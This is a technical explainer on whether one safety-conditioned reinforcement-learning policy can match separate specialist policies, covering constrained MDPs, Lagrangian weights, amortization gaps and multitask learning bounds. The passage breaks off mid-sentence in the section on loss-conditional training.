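# One Steerable Model or Many Specialists: What an Adjustable Safety Level Costs

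## What is compared: one adjustable policy or one policy per safety level

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action the system could take in a given situation. A robot's policy maps sensor readings to motor commands, and a language model acts as a policy when it maps a prompt to a response. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using a number called the reward to score how well the task went. Where actions can also do harm, designers keep a separate number called the cost, which adds up harms such as collisions, broken speed limits and dangerous answers. Lowering the cost usually lowers the reward too. For example, a car that never comes near another vehicle is slow, and a chatbot that refuses every doubtful question is not very useful.

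How much cost is tolerable depends on the setting. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can use one threshold on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. A developer who has to serve several safety levels can train a separate policy for each level $s$, called a specialist and written $\pi_s$, and switch between them. The developer can instead train one conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid \text{state}, s)$, which takes the level as an input along with the state, so that a single set of parameters gives the probability of action $a$ at every level.

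*Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) describes how to train a conditioned model, using the simple case of image compression, where smaller files mean lower picture quality. For each training example, the training procedure picks a random setting, feeds it to the network, and uses the same setting to compute the loss, the number that training reduces. Before then, the standard practice was to train and keep several models, one per setting.

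### The constrained problem

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the de facto standard for this kind of problem. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit $d$ on the total:

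$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward of an episode and $J_C$ is its expected total cost. Many papers discount later steps, which changes nothing important. A specialist solves this problem for one value of $d$, while a conditioned policy has to solve it for a range of values.

The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, so a policy can meet it and still have a high cost in some of them. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 10. Ray and colleagues mention stricter limits on the probability of a high total cost, the average cost of the worst episodes, or the expected cost in every state. Research on adjustable limits has mostly used the plain average.

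A developer can state the safety level in three forms. A cost limit is a number in the same units as the cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) treats it as a budget that the policy receives as input at every step, and a smaller budget makes the policy more conservative. A preference weight is a share of the training objective. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) uses pairs of weights that sum to one, so (0.3, 0.7) puts 30% of the weight on helpfulness and 70% on harmlessness. A written rule is an instruction in ordinary language, such as "give drug doses only to clinicians".

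These forms specify different things. A limit sets an outcome, and anyone can check afterwards whether the policy stayed within it. With a weight, only the rate of exchange between goals is set, so the resulting level of harm isn't known in advance. A rule can specify which harms count and for whom, which a single number can't, but it has no unit, so a person or another model has to judge each response before violations can be counted.

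### From limits to weights

Limits and weights are nevertheless close relatives. The link between them is the Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. Dividing this objective by $1+\lambda$ gives two preference weights, $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the task and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on avoiding cost. For example, $\lambda = 3$ puts a weight of 0.75 on safety.

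An algorithm can find the right penalty weight for a given limit by alternating between two steps. It improves the policy at the current weight, then raises the weight if the policy breaks the limit and lowers it otherwise. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this method, and *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) formulates the same construction for a language model. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, which is a mild condition, then there is a weight at which the penalized problem and the constrained problem have the same best value.

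But the same best value does not mean the same policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two positions, left and right, where only the first move counts. An agent that starts on the right stays there and scores 1 for the task and 1 for safety. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which scores 0 on both, or move right, which scores 1 for the task and −1 for safety. The average safety score must be at least zero.

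Suppose that two episodes in three start on the left. Always moving breaks the requirement, with an average safety score of −1/3. Never moving meets it but earns a task score of only 1/3. The best policy moves half the time, which gives an average safety score of exactly 0 and a task score of 2/3. But no weight on safety makes this policy the only best choice. With weight $\lambda$, each move adds $1-\lambda$ to the weighted total, so always moving is best when $\lambda < 1$, never moving is best when $\lambda > 1$, and every policy ties when $\lambda = 1$.

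The correct multiplier is therefore 1, but knowing it does not help to find the policy. The same multiplier is correct for every safety requirement between −1/3 and 1/3. Here, a policy conditioned on the multiplier would offer two behaviours, while one conditioned on the limit would offer a continuum. The multiplier also fails to distinguish limits at the permissive end, where it is zero for every limit too loose to matter. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) likewise warns against fixing the multiplier, even at its optimal value.

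Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a patrol task where an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. Their solution is to train a policy that takes the multipliers as inputs, and to keep updating the multipliers while the policy runs. Each multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. The agent switches between behaviours that would each be unacceptable alone, but its average over time meets the requirements. This is also a conditioned policy, but an algorithm adjusts its input instead of a user.

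How much this matters for language models is less clear. Preference training usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as Karouzos and Aletras do. The penalty breaks ties, so each weight has a single best policy, at least for a model flexible enough to reach it. A practical problem remains, which Ray and colleagues raise, because nobody knows the correct trade-off parameter for a desired safety specification before running the training. Normalization can make a weight even harder to interpret. Karouzos and Aletras rescale each reward within every group of sampled responses, so a weight of 0.5 in their method does not correspond to any fixed exchange rate between the raw scores.

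### The measured gap

The measured gap is what the trained specialists score minus what the trained conditioned policy scores at the same safety level. It needs two parts, because safety and reward do not add up. Violation is the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds its limit, or zero if it does not:

$$\text{violation} = \max\{0,\ \text{cost} - d\}$$

The gap has two parts: extra violation, which is the conditioned policy's violation minus the specialist's, and lost reward, which is the specialist's reward minus the conditioned policy's. A positive value for either means the conditioned policy does worse than the specialist on that measure. Either value can also be negative, because a trained specialist may not be the best possible one.

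Yao and colleagues rank the safer policy higher unless both policies stay within the safety limit, in which case the one with more reward ranks higher. They put safety first because a policy can usually get more reward by being less safe. A policy that ignores its limit is solving an easier problem, so its higher reward doesn't show how well it would have done within the limit.

An invented example shows the bookkeeping. Two specialists, for limits of 10 and 40, just meet their limits.

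| Limit | Specialist | Conditioned policy | Extra violation | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | reward 50, cost 10 | reward 52, cost 14 | 4 | no valid comparison |
| 40 | reward 80, cost 40 | reward 78, cost 38 | 0 | 2 |

At the strict limit, the conditioned policy earns 2 points more than the specialist, but it exceeds the limit by 4 units, so the extra reward does not count as a gain. At the loose limit, both policies comply and the conditioned policy earns 2 points less. Mean reward is 65 for both approaches, so the average hides these differences. Staying 2 units under the loose limit does not make up for exceeding the strict one, because each limit must be met separately.

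The 4 units of extra violation could have two causes. The policy may be unable to perform well at low cost, or it may be able to but respond to its input with an offset, so that an input of 7 would bring the cost down to 10 with a reward of 49. In the second case, a developer could relabel the inputs and lose only 1 point of reward. We can't distinguish these causes from the gap measured at a stated level, which is one reason to look at the whole range of behaviours as well.

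### Judging the whole range

Measures of the whole range assess which trade-offs are available, regardless of the labels. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. In the example, none of the four policies beats another on both reward and cost, so all four are on the front of the combined set. But a developer could also choose between the specialists at random before each episode, running the permissive one with probability 4/30 and the strict one otherwise. This mixture would have an expected cost of 14 and an expected reward of 54, which beats the conditioned policy's reward of 52 at the same cost.

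Hypervolume summarizes a set of trade-offs in one number, the area of score pairs that a method's policies match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. With the reference at reward 0 and cost 50, the specialists cover an area of 2,300 and the conditioned policy 2,184. Moving the reference to reward 45 and leaving the cost at 50 reverses the order, with 500 for the specialists and 564 for the conditioned policy. The number of settings also matters, since an extra policy can only add area. Karouzos and Aletras evaluate conditioned policies at eleven weights and each set of specialists at five. This fairly reflects what a user gets, but it gives the conditioned policies more chances to add area.

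Span is how far a score moves when the safety level goes from one end of its range to the other. In the example, the reward span is 30 for the specialists and 26 for the conditioned policy. A span near zero means that the input hardly changes the behaviour, even if that behaviour is good. A wider span is not always better. In one of Karouzos and Aletras's comparisons, the method with the widest accuracy span had a lower hypervolume than their own method because its additional range lay toward lower accuracy.

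### Equal budgets

A comparison is fair only if both sides get the same resources, which can mean two things. If the budget is matched per policy, each specialist gets as much data and compute, and as many parameters, as the conditioned policy. If the budget is matched in total, the specialists split that amount.

Changing the size of the specialist models can reverse the result of the comparison. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks on four vision tasks at once. The total loss of these networks was on average 10.69% worse than that of four single-task networks each the same size, but 4.86% better than that of four each a quarter of the size. They matched the computation each network needs per image and gave every network the same training data. Their tasks differ far more than two safety levels do, so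 the figures do not carry over to safety levels.

Karouzos and Aletras train every policy on the same amount of data. Their conditioned model learns from 32,000 sampled responses, and so does each of five specialists, for a specialist total of 160,000. If the conditioned model matches the specialists, it does so with a fifth of their combined data. If it does worse, the cause may be the specialists' larger total rather than a limit of conditioning. Testing this would require training each specialist on 6,400 responses to equalise the totals. Comparing policies at equal total data is more relevant to a developer with a fixed training budget, while comparing them at equal data per policy is more relevant to one who needs the best possible behaviour at a single safety level and can pay for it.

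### Three views

One view is that the specialists will perform better, because a single function that serves every safety level has to compromise somewhere, a loss known as the amortization gap. Another is that the shared model will match or beat them, because the levels are what Dosovitskiy calls "very related problems" and training at one level can improve behaviour at nearby levels. A third is that a developer needs only a few trained policies, perhaps one strict and one permissive, and can reach the levels in between by merging their parameters or choosing between them case by case.

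## Why specialists should win: the amortization gap

The theoretical case for specialists comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics where researchers have defined and measured the performance lost by using one function for many problems.

### The gap in variational inference

A latent-variable model explains each observation $x$, such as an image of a handwritten digit, by hidden variables $z$, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes. Inferring $z$ from $x$ means finding the posterior distribution $p(z \mid x)$, which is usually too hard to compute exactly. Variational inference approximates the posterior by searching a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, for the closest member $q$.

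A program can run this search from scratch for every image. A variational autoencoder instead trains an encoder, a network that maps any image directly to its $q$. This is called amortization because it spreads the computation for the search over all the images. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, reports that an encoder handled a batch of 1,024 digits in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the same problems from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

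Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much accuracy the encoder gives up. They score a distribution by $\mathcal{L}[q]$, a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. The bound is exact when $q$ equals the true posterior and gets looser as the two differ. If $q^*$ is the best member of the family for a particular image and $q$ is the encoder's answer, the encoder's total shortfall is the sum of two gaps:

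$$\text{approximation gap} = \log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*], \qquad \text{amortization gap} = \mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]$$

The approximation gap exists because no member of the family fits the posterior perfectly, so it would remain even if we searched for the best member separately for each image. The amortization gap is the additional loss from using one encoder for all images.

To estimate $q^*$, they took trained autoencoders and optimized $q$ separately for each image in a sample until the bound stopped improving. These individually fitted distributions correspond to specialists. The table gives the results for Gaussian $q$ in nats (natural-log units), so a gap of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

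| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap, which is the loss from using a shared encoder, accounted for about half of the total loss on digits and 72% on photographs, the harder data. A more flexible family of distributions cut the approximation gap on photographs to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap was then 42.12 nats.

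### From encoders to policies

Reinforcement learning already uses amortization. Amos points out that choosing the best action in each state is an optimization problem, and that a policy network predicts the answer instead of solving the problem each time. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) estimates the resulting gap by taking the action distribution a policy proposes, improving it with extra gradient steps for that state alone, and measuring how much its estimated value rises. So even a specialist shares one network across states. This section is about the additional sharing in a conditioned policy, which uses the same network across safety levels too.

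Let $J(\pi, s)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ at level $s$, with violations penalized so heavily that no policy gains by breaking its limit. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that a specialist's network can represent, and let $\pi^*_s$ be the best of them at level $s$. A conditioned policy $f$ behaves at level $s$ like some policy $f_s$. If $f_s$ also belongs to $\Pi$, then

$$J(\pi^*_s, s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, s) \ge J(f_s, s),$$

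$$\text{so the amortization gap } A_f(s) = J(\pi^*_s, s) - J(f_s, s) \ge 0.$$

Margossian and Blei (2023) make the same argument for encoders in *Amortized Variational Inference*. Fitting each answer separately can produce any set of answers that a shared function can. It can also give different answers to two identical inputs, which a shared function can't do.

This proof assumes that the specialists are optimal and that their networks can represent every behaviour available to the conditioned policy. A conditioned network four times the size of each specialist could break the second assumption, which is one reason the result of Standley and colleagues depended on the size of the single-task networks. The inequality applies only to the combined score, not to reward alone.

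### Three sources of loss

A trained conditioned policy can fall short of the best specialists because its network is too limited, because its training did not cover the levels that users choose, or because training did not find the best parameters. To separate these, let $f^{\text{use}}$ be the best conditioned policy that the network can represent, on average over the levels that users will choose. Let $f^{\text{train}}$ be the best one on average over the training levels, and $\hat f$ the one that training actually produces. Then at any level $s$

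$$A_{\hat f}(s) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*_s, s) - J(f^{\text{use}}_s, s)}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{J(f^{\text{use}}_s, s) - J(f^{\text{train}}_s, s)}_{\text{coverage}} + \underbrace{J(f^{\text{train}}_s, s) - J(\hat f_s, s)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

The capacity term can't be negative at any level. The coverage term can be negative at a single level, but not on average over the levels in use. Similarly, the optimization term can't be negative on average over the training levels.

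A larger network reduces the amortization gap. When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units, the gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on images of digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on images of clothing. In another test, they replaced a trained model's encoder with a linear one and kept the rest of the model fixed. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats, while the approximation gap was 1.91.

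These gaps were measured on the training images, however. The larger encoder overfitted the clothing images, and its bound on held-out ones was clearly worse than that of a smaller encoder with a more flexible $q$, although the two models described the data about equally well.

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) go further in *Amortized Inference Regularization* by deliberately restricting the encoder. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces the encoder to produce similar outputs for similar images. On test images, this reduced the combined approximation and amortization gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for object silhouettes. The gap rose from 12.03 to 12.56 for handwritten characters, but the model's fit to the test data improved on all three datasets.

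The same technique would push a conditioned policy to behave similarly at neighbouring safety levels. That should help where the ideal behaviour changes slowly with the level and hurt where it changes quickly.

**Coverage.** Training usually minimizes the average loss over safety levels, while a user needs good behaviour at one level. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same mismatch in a network that estimates a simulator's parameters from data. The network trains on many simulated datasets, but the analyst cares about its accuracy on one real dataset. Under smoothness assumptions, the paper bounds the amortization gap at that dataset by terms that depend on how far the training datasets are from it. Giving more weight to nearby simulations reduces every term.

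The equivalent for a conditioned policy is to train more often at the levels where errors matter most. But reweighting can't supply missing data. Kelly and colleagues treat the error from extrapolating beyond the simulations as a separate component, which their bound does not control. A policy trained on cost limits between 20 and 100 has the same problem when a user asks for a limit of 5.

**Optimization.** More training reduces this term, unless the levels pull the parameters in conflicting directions, a form of interference. A developer can also refine the shared network's answer for each case, which Amos calls semi-amortized optimization. In every environment tested in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, policies that refined their action distributions over several steps had lower estimated gaps, on average, than policies that produced them in one step. These estimates come from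 learned value functions, which may be biased. Training with more refinement steps also generally improved performance on a simulated running robot. A developer could similarly fine-tune a conditioned policy at one important level, but each such level would need its own training run and its own copy of any changed parameters, which account for most of the expense of specialists.

### Why the strict end suffers most

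An invented example shows how a small average gap can hide a large one at a single level. Let $s$ run from 0, where no risk is allowed, to 1, and suppose that the ideal policy takes a risk of exactly $\sqrt{s}$. A specialist can match this at any given level. The conditioned policy is so limited that its risk has to be a straight line, $a + bs$, and training minimizes the mean squared error over uniformly distributed levels:

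$$\min_{a,b} \int_0^1 \left(\sqrt{s} - a - bs\right)^2 ds$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ to zero gives two equations:

$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}b = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{3}b = \tfrac{2}{5}$$

The solution is $b = 0.8$ and $a = 4/15 \approx 0.267$, so the best line is $0.267 + 0.8s$. Its mean squared error is small, at $1/450$ or about 0.0022, but at $s = 0$ the policy takes a risk of 0.267 when it should take none. The squared error there is 0.071, 32 times the mean.

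Now suppose the developer uses a more flexible model that can represent any quadratic. The best one is $0.171 + 1.371s - 0.571s^2$. Its mean squared error is about 0.0004, less than a fifth of the line's, but its risk at $s = 0$ is still 0.171, only 36% lower than the line's. The squared error at the strict end is now 72 times the mean.

The pattern continues for polynomials of any degree $n$. The best fit has

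$$\text{risk at } s=0: \ \frac{2(n+1)}{(2n+1)(2n+3)}, \qquad \text{mean squared error}: \ \frac{1}{2(2n+1)^2(2n+3)^2}$$

For large $n$, doubling the degree divides the mean squared error by about 16 but only halves the risk at the strict end. Getting that risk below 0.01 takes a polynomial of degree 50, whose mean squared error is about five billionths. A developer who tracks only the average error would therefore stop adding capacity far too early.

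The strict end is hard to fit because the slope of $\sqrt{s}$ is infinite at zero, so the ideal behaviour changes very quickly at first as the level rises from zero. Real policies may not have this shape, but it is plausible when the first small allowance of risk allows many useful actions, as when a chatbot goes from refusing every medical question to answering the safest ones.

A developer can also improve the strict end without adding capacity by changing the training objective. The table compares two such changes with the fits above.

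| Conditioned policy | Risk at $s=0$ (ideal 0) | Risk at $s=1$ (ideal 1) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best line | 0.267 | 1.067 | 0.0022 |
| Best quadratic | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.0004 |
| Best line with half of training below $s = 0.25$ | 0.188 | 1.125 | 0.0039 |
| Best line that never exceeds the ideal risk | 0 | 1 | 0.0333 |

A developer who uses a straight line can only choose where the error falls. In the third row, the training levels are drawn with density $1/(2\sqrt{s})$ instead of uniformly. The line then does nearly as well as the quadratic at the strict end, but overshoots more at the permissive end, and its average error rises by about three quarters. The line $s$ in the last row never takes too much risk, but its mean squared error is 15 times that of the best line. It is most over-cautious at $s = 0.25$, where it takes half the ideal risk.

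If the network receives $\sqrt{s}$ instead of $s$, a straight line fits perfectly and the gap is zero. In practice nobody knows the ideal curve in advance, but how a developer encodes the safety level can matter as much as the size of the network.

The example also measures errors in risk, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning is scored on its objective. Amos similarly distinguishes training a network to copy known solutions from training it directly on the objective. Copying penalizes equally large errors equally, even when their consequences differ greatly. An objective with a heavy penalty for violations would push the line down towards the last row of the table.

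### When the gap can be closed

Margossian and Blei give an exact condition for a zero amortization gap. If $x_n$ is the input for problem $n$ and $\nu^*_n$ is the best separately fitted solution, then the shared function $f$ has to satisfy

$$f(x_n) = \nu^*_n \quad \text{for all } n$$

This requires that identical inputs have identical best solutions, because otherwise no such function exists, and that the network be flexible enough to represent the function. A larger network can help only with the second requirement.

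They show that the statistical models meeting the first requirement are generally those in which each observation has its own hidden variable and the hidden variables of different observations are not directly linked. In one example, a linear model, the best estimate for each observation is a linear function of that observation, and the variance is the same for all of them. A shared function with three parameters therefore matches separate fitting exactly, however many observations there are. In their experiments on more complex models, including a Bayesian neural network, the shared function also did not need more parameters as the number of observations grew.

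Other models fail the first requirement. In one type of time series, the best solution depends on both the current and previous observations, so a function that receives only the current one can't find it. Giving the function both observations closes the gap. Margossian and Blei show that in a hidden Markov model, where each hidden state depends on the one before it, even a function that receives additional observations can't, in general, match separate fitting.

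For a conditioned policy, the condition means that the safety input has to determine the best behaviour. The multiplier doesn't do this in the earlier example of the agent that starts on the left or the right, so no network could close the gap there with the multiplier as its only safety input. Similarly, if a hospital and a school both ask for "strict" but mean different things, two specialists can serve them both, while a conditioned policy that receives only the word "strict" has to compromise. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) lists published sequential models whose inference networks are conditioned on only part of the relevant information, so this kind of omission does happen in practice.

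Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, separates the losses that a design change can cure from those that persist. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a curve from measured points and gives an exact uncertainty for each prediction, but its computing cost grows with the cube of the number of points. A neural process is a network that approximates these predictions at a cost proportional to the number of points. It encodes each point, averages the results into a summary of fixed length, and predicts from the summary. Young identifies three losses:

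- **Label contamination.** In a Gaussian process with known settings, the uncertainty depends on where the measurements are, but not on the values measured. The neural process mixes locations and values in one summary, so its uncertainty changes with the values as well. In a trained network, the main part of this error stayed at about 0.21 as the number of points rose from 5 to 1,000. More data does not remove it, but a design that computes uncertainty from the locations alone would.
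- **Information bottleneck.** A summary of fixed length can't record every detail of where the points are. Part of this loss shrinks as the summary gets longer, quickly for smooth curves and slowly for rough ones.
- **Amortization error.** One network has to serve every set of points. Much of this loss comes from the averaging step, and a different kind of summary largely cures it.

Averaging features can discard information the network needs. With a one-number summary, measurements at positions 0.10 and 0.90 have the same average as measurements at 0.45 and 0.55, so the network has to give the same answer for both pairs. But the correct variance of the hidden variable is 0.30 for the widely spaced pair and 0.94 for the close pair. Averaging the products of the features instead preserves the difference. With a three-number encoding, this reduced the amortization gap fivefold for 50 points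 and fiftyfold for 500.

Young calls label contamination irreducible only within designs that pass uncertainty through a summary containing the measured values. Similarly, enlarging a conditioned policy's later layers will not help if the network never receives the information that separates two safety levels, or loses it at an early stage. If the information is available and the gap persists, the causes to check are capacity, coverage and optimization.

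### One model against specialists on an equal budget

*CogFormer* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) gives a measured example of the gap with matched budgets. It studies psychological models of decision-making, which explain a person's choices and reaction times by hidden quantities such as how fast they take in evidence. Researchers often fit many variants of a model, with different quantities fixed or allowed to vary between conditions, and they usually train a separate inference network for each variant. The CogFormer network instead takes a description of the variant as an input, so it is the counterpart of a conditioned policy.

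The comparison uses five variants from each of three families of decision models. Each specialist trained on 6.4 million simulated datasets, for a total of 32 million per family. A single CogFormer for each family also trained on 32 million, but these came from randomly drawn variants instead of only the five used in the test. The table shows the median error in the estimated quantities and the calibration error, which measures how unreliable the stated uncertainty is. Lower is better for both.

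| Family of decision models | Error: specialists | Error: CogFormer | Calibration error: specialists | Calibration error: CogFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (two options) | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Racing diffusion | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.026 |
| Circular diffusion (continuous response) | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

The conditioned model's error was 11–12% higher than the specialists' in two families and equal in the third. In the racing family, its calibration error was less than half theirs, so the measured gap there was clearly negative. Widening the scope further made performance modestly worse. One CogFormer for all three families, also trained on 32 million simulations, had errors of 0.091, 0.117 and 0.087.

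Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the specialists' answers from CogFormer's. It scored between 0.67 and 0.70, where 0.5 would mean the two were indistinguishable. Estimates of single quantities were very similar, so the answers differed mainly in how they related the quantities to each other. This test can't show which answers are better, because the specialists are approximations too.

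The classifier's scores moved towards 0.5 as CogFormer's training increased from 6.4 million simulations, the number used for one specialist, to 32 million, the total for all five. Differences were generally larger for variants with more quantities to estimate. Huang and colleagues conclude that more simulations can reduce the gap. The trend supports this, but the curve stops at 32 million, so it doesn't show whether the gap would eventually disappear.

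In a comparison of four network sizes with a shorter training run, adding layers helped only up to a point. The error fell from 0.179 for the smallest network to 0.124 for the second largest, but the largest had an error of 0.127 and about twice the calibration error.

### Real specialists are not optimal either

The proof that the gap can't be negative compares a conditioned policy with the best possible specialist. An experiment compares it with a trained specialist $\hat\pi_s$, which has a shortfall of its own:

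$$\underbrace{J(\hat\pi_s, s) - J(\hat f_s, s)}_{\text{measured gap}} = \underbrace{J(\pi^*_s, s) - J(\hat f_s, s)}_{\text{conditioned policy's shortfall}} - \underbrace{J(\pi^*_s, s) - J(\hat\pi_s, s)}_{\text{specialist's shortfall}}$$

The measured gap is negative whenever the specialist falls further short of the optimum than the conditioned policy does. This is consistent with the theory and explains how CogFormer could be better calibrated than specialists in one family. Conditioned models have also reportedly beaten specialists in some language-model experiments.

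Defenders of specialists can answer that this is a matter of budget. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a result of this kind for tasks with distinct phases, where a developer can train one policy for all the phases or one for each. Suppose that specialist $m$ would beat the shared policy by $G_m$ with unlimited data, and that it needs $B_{0,m}$ samples to get within $\delta$ of that advantage, where $\delta$ is smaller than $G_m$. If it receives a share $\zeta_m$ of the total budget $B$, then every specialist keeps an advantage of at least $G_m - \delta$ when

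$$B \ge \max_m \frac{B_{0,m}}{\zeta_m}$$

For example, if each of five specialists needs a million samples and they share the budget equally, 5 million samples are enough. If one of them receives only 1% of the budget, the total has to be 100 million. The total depends on the specialist that needs the most samples relative to its share. For safety levels, that could easily be the specialist for the strictest level, if few training examples are relevant to it.

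The theorem assumes that each specialist would win with unlimited data, so it can't show that specialists win in general. The budget it gives is sufficient but not necessary, so specialists may keep their advantage with less. Below that budget, the outcome depends on how much each specialist loses by training alone. Amos suggests that a shared optimizer may do well on problems where separate optimization performs poorly, because it can use information from the other problems.

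## Why one conditioned model could match them: learning shared across safety levels

Policies for neighbouring safety levels share most of their knowledge. A cautious driving policy and a bold one both have to recognise pedestrians, judge distances and predict how quickly the car will stop. They differ mainly in how much room they leave. Similarly, a strict chatbot and a permissive one both have to recognise that a question is about drug doses before they can treat it differently. Training a specialist for each level repeats all this learning, while a conditioned policy can learn it once, from its experience at every level.

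### Dividing the cost of shared features

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, calculated how much this sharing can save. They split each predictor into a representation, which turns the raw input into $K$ features and is the same for every task, and a small head, which turns those features into an answer for one task. They choose the representation and all the heads together to minimize the average loss over $n$ examples from each of $T$ tasks.

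Their result limits the excess error, which is the average error of the trained predictors minus the lowest average error that any representation and heads of the same type could reach. For linear features, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess error is at most

$$\underbrace{c_1 B K\sqrt{\frac{\|C\|_1}{nT}}}_{\text{learning the features}} + \underbrace{c_2 B\sqrt{\frac{K\,\|C\|_\infty}{n}}}_{\text{learning the heads}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{nT}}}_{\text{chance}}$$

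Here $B$ limits the size of the heads' weights, $\|C\|_1$ is the mean squared length of the inputs, and $\|C\|_\infty$ is the most that any single direction contributes to that mean. The theorem leaves the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ unspecified. The first term shrinks as the number of tasks $T$ grows, because all $nT$ examples help to determine the features. The second does not depend on $T$, since only a task's own $n$ examples help to determine its head.

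For example, if the inputs spread evenly over 50 dimensions, there are five features, and both constants equal 1, the feature term is $\sqrt{250/T}$ times the head term. The table leaves out the chance term and gives values as multiples of the head term for $n$ examples.

| Arrangement | Examples per setting | Features | Head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting, trained alone | $n$ | 15.8 | 1.0 | 16.8 |
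| Ten settings with shared features | $n$ | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| One setting, trained alone on ten times the data | $10n$ | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

The shared model does better here when total data is matched, because ten specialists with $n$ examples each have a bound almost three times as high. It does slightly worse when each specialist gets $10n$ examples, as many as the shared model uses in total, because the specialist's head also learns from the extra examples.

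These figures are upper limits on the error, and the unknown constants could change their order. A specialist could also skip the features and fit a linear predictor directly to the 50 inputs. The standard bound for that is $B/\sqrt{n}$, or 3.2 in the table's units, and sharing would need at least 54 tasks to get below it, so ten would not be enough. Maurer and colleagues conclude that sharing can help when the tasks depend on a few features of high-dimensional data, but isn't worth the extra computation when the data has about as many dimensions as features. Deep networks usually work with high-dimensional inputs such as images or text, and a specialist network has to learn its own features, so its case is closer to the first row of the table.

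The argument for sharing depends on good shared features existing. Maurer and colleagues call this a "fundamental hope" rather than an assumption, because their theorem holds either way. The theorem bounds the gap between the trained model and the best shared representation available. If every shared representation suits some of the tasks badly, the trained model may come close to the best one and still perform poorly. This is the capacity loss described in the previous section, and the bound does not account for it. The bound also covers only the average over tasks, so one strict level could do much worse than the rest.

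They tested the theory on simulated classification tasks with 50-dimensional inputs, varying the number of tasks and the number of examples per task from 5 to 150. The shared model beat separate training when there were many tasks with few examples each. Giving it five features when the tasks needed two reduced this advantage a little. Giving it two when they needed five hurt its performance severely, but it still beat separate training in the same range of conditions.

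One difference between a conditioned policy and this model is that a conditioned policy usually has no separate head for each level. For example, if the head's weights are a linear function of the safety level, five features require ten parameters for any number of levels, while ten separate heads require 50. This makes the head easier to learn but restricts how its weights can vary between levels.

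The theorem also assumes that each task brings its own independent examples. This is roughly true in reinforcement learning, since a policy collects new episodes at each level. But an image classifier trained at ten settings often uses the same images for all of them, so the extra settings add no independent examples. Sharing can still save computation in that case, and learning one setting may guide the network towards features that help at another, but the bound doesn't guarantee a gain.

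### Training on a random weight

The main method for training such a model is loss-conditional training, which Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, in *You Only Train Once*, introduced in 2020. This is the procedure described earlier for image compression, which draws a random setting for each example and uses it both as an input to the network and in the loss. Let $\lambda$ stand for the setting, such as the weight on one goal, and $P$ for the distribution it comes from. Over many steps, training minimizes the average loss over both the data $D$ and the settings, which Lieberman, Ravindran and colleagues (2024), in *Training over a Distribution of Hyperparameters*, write as

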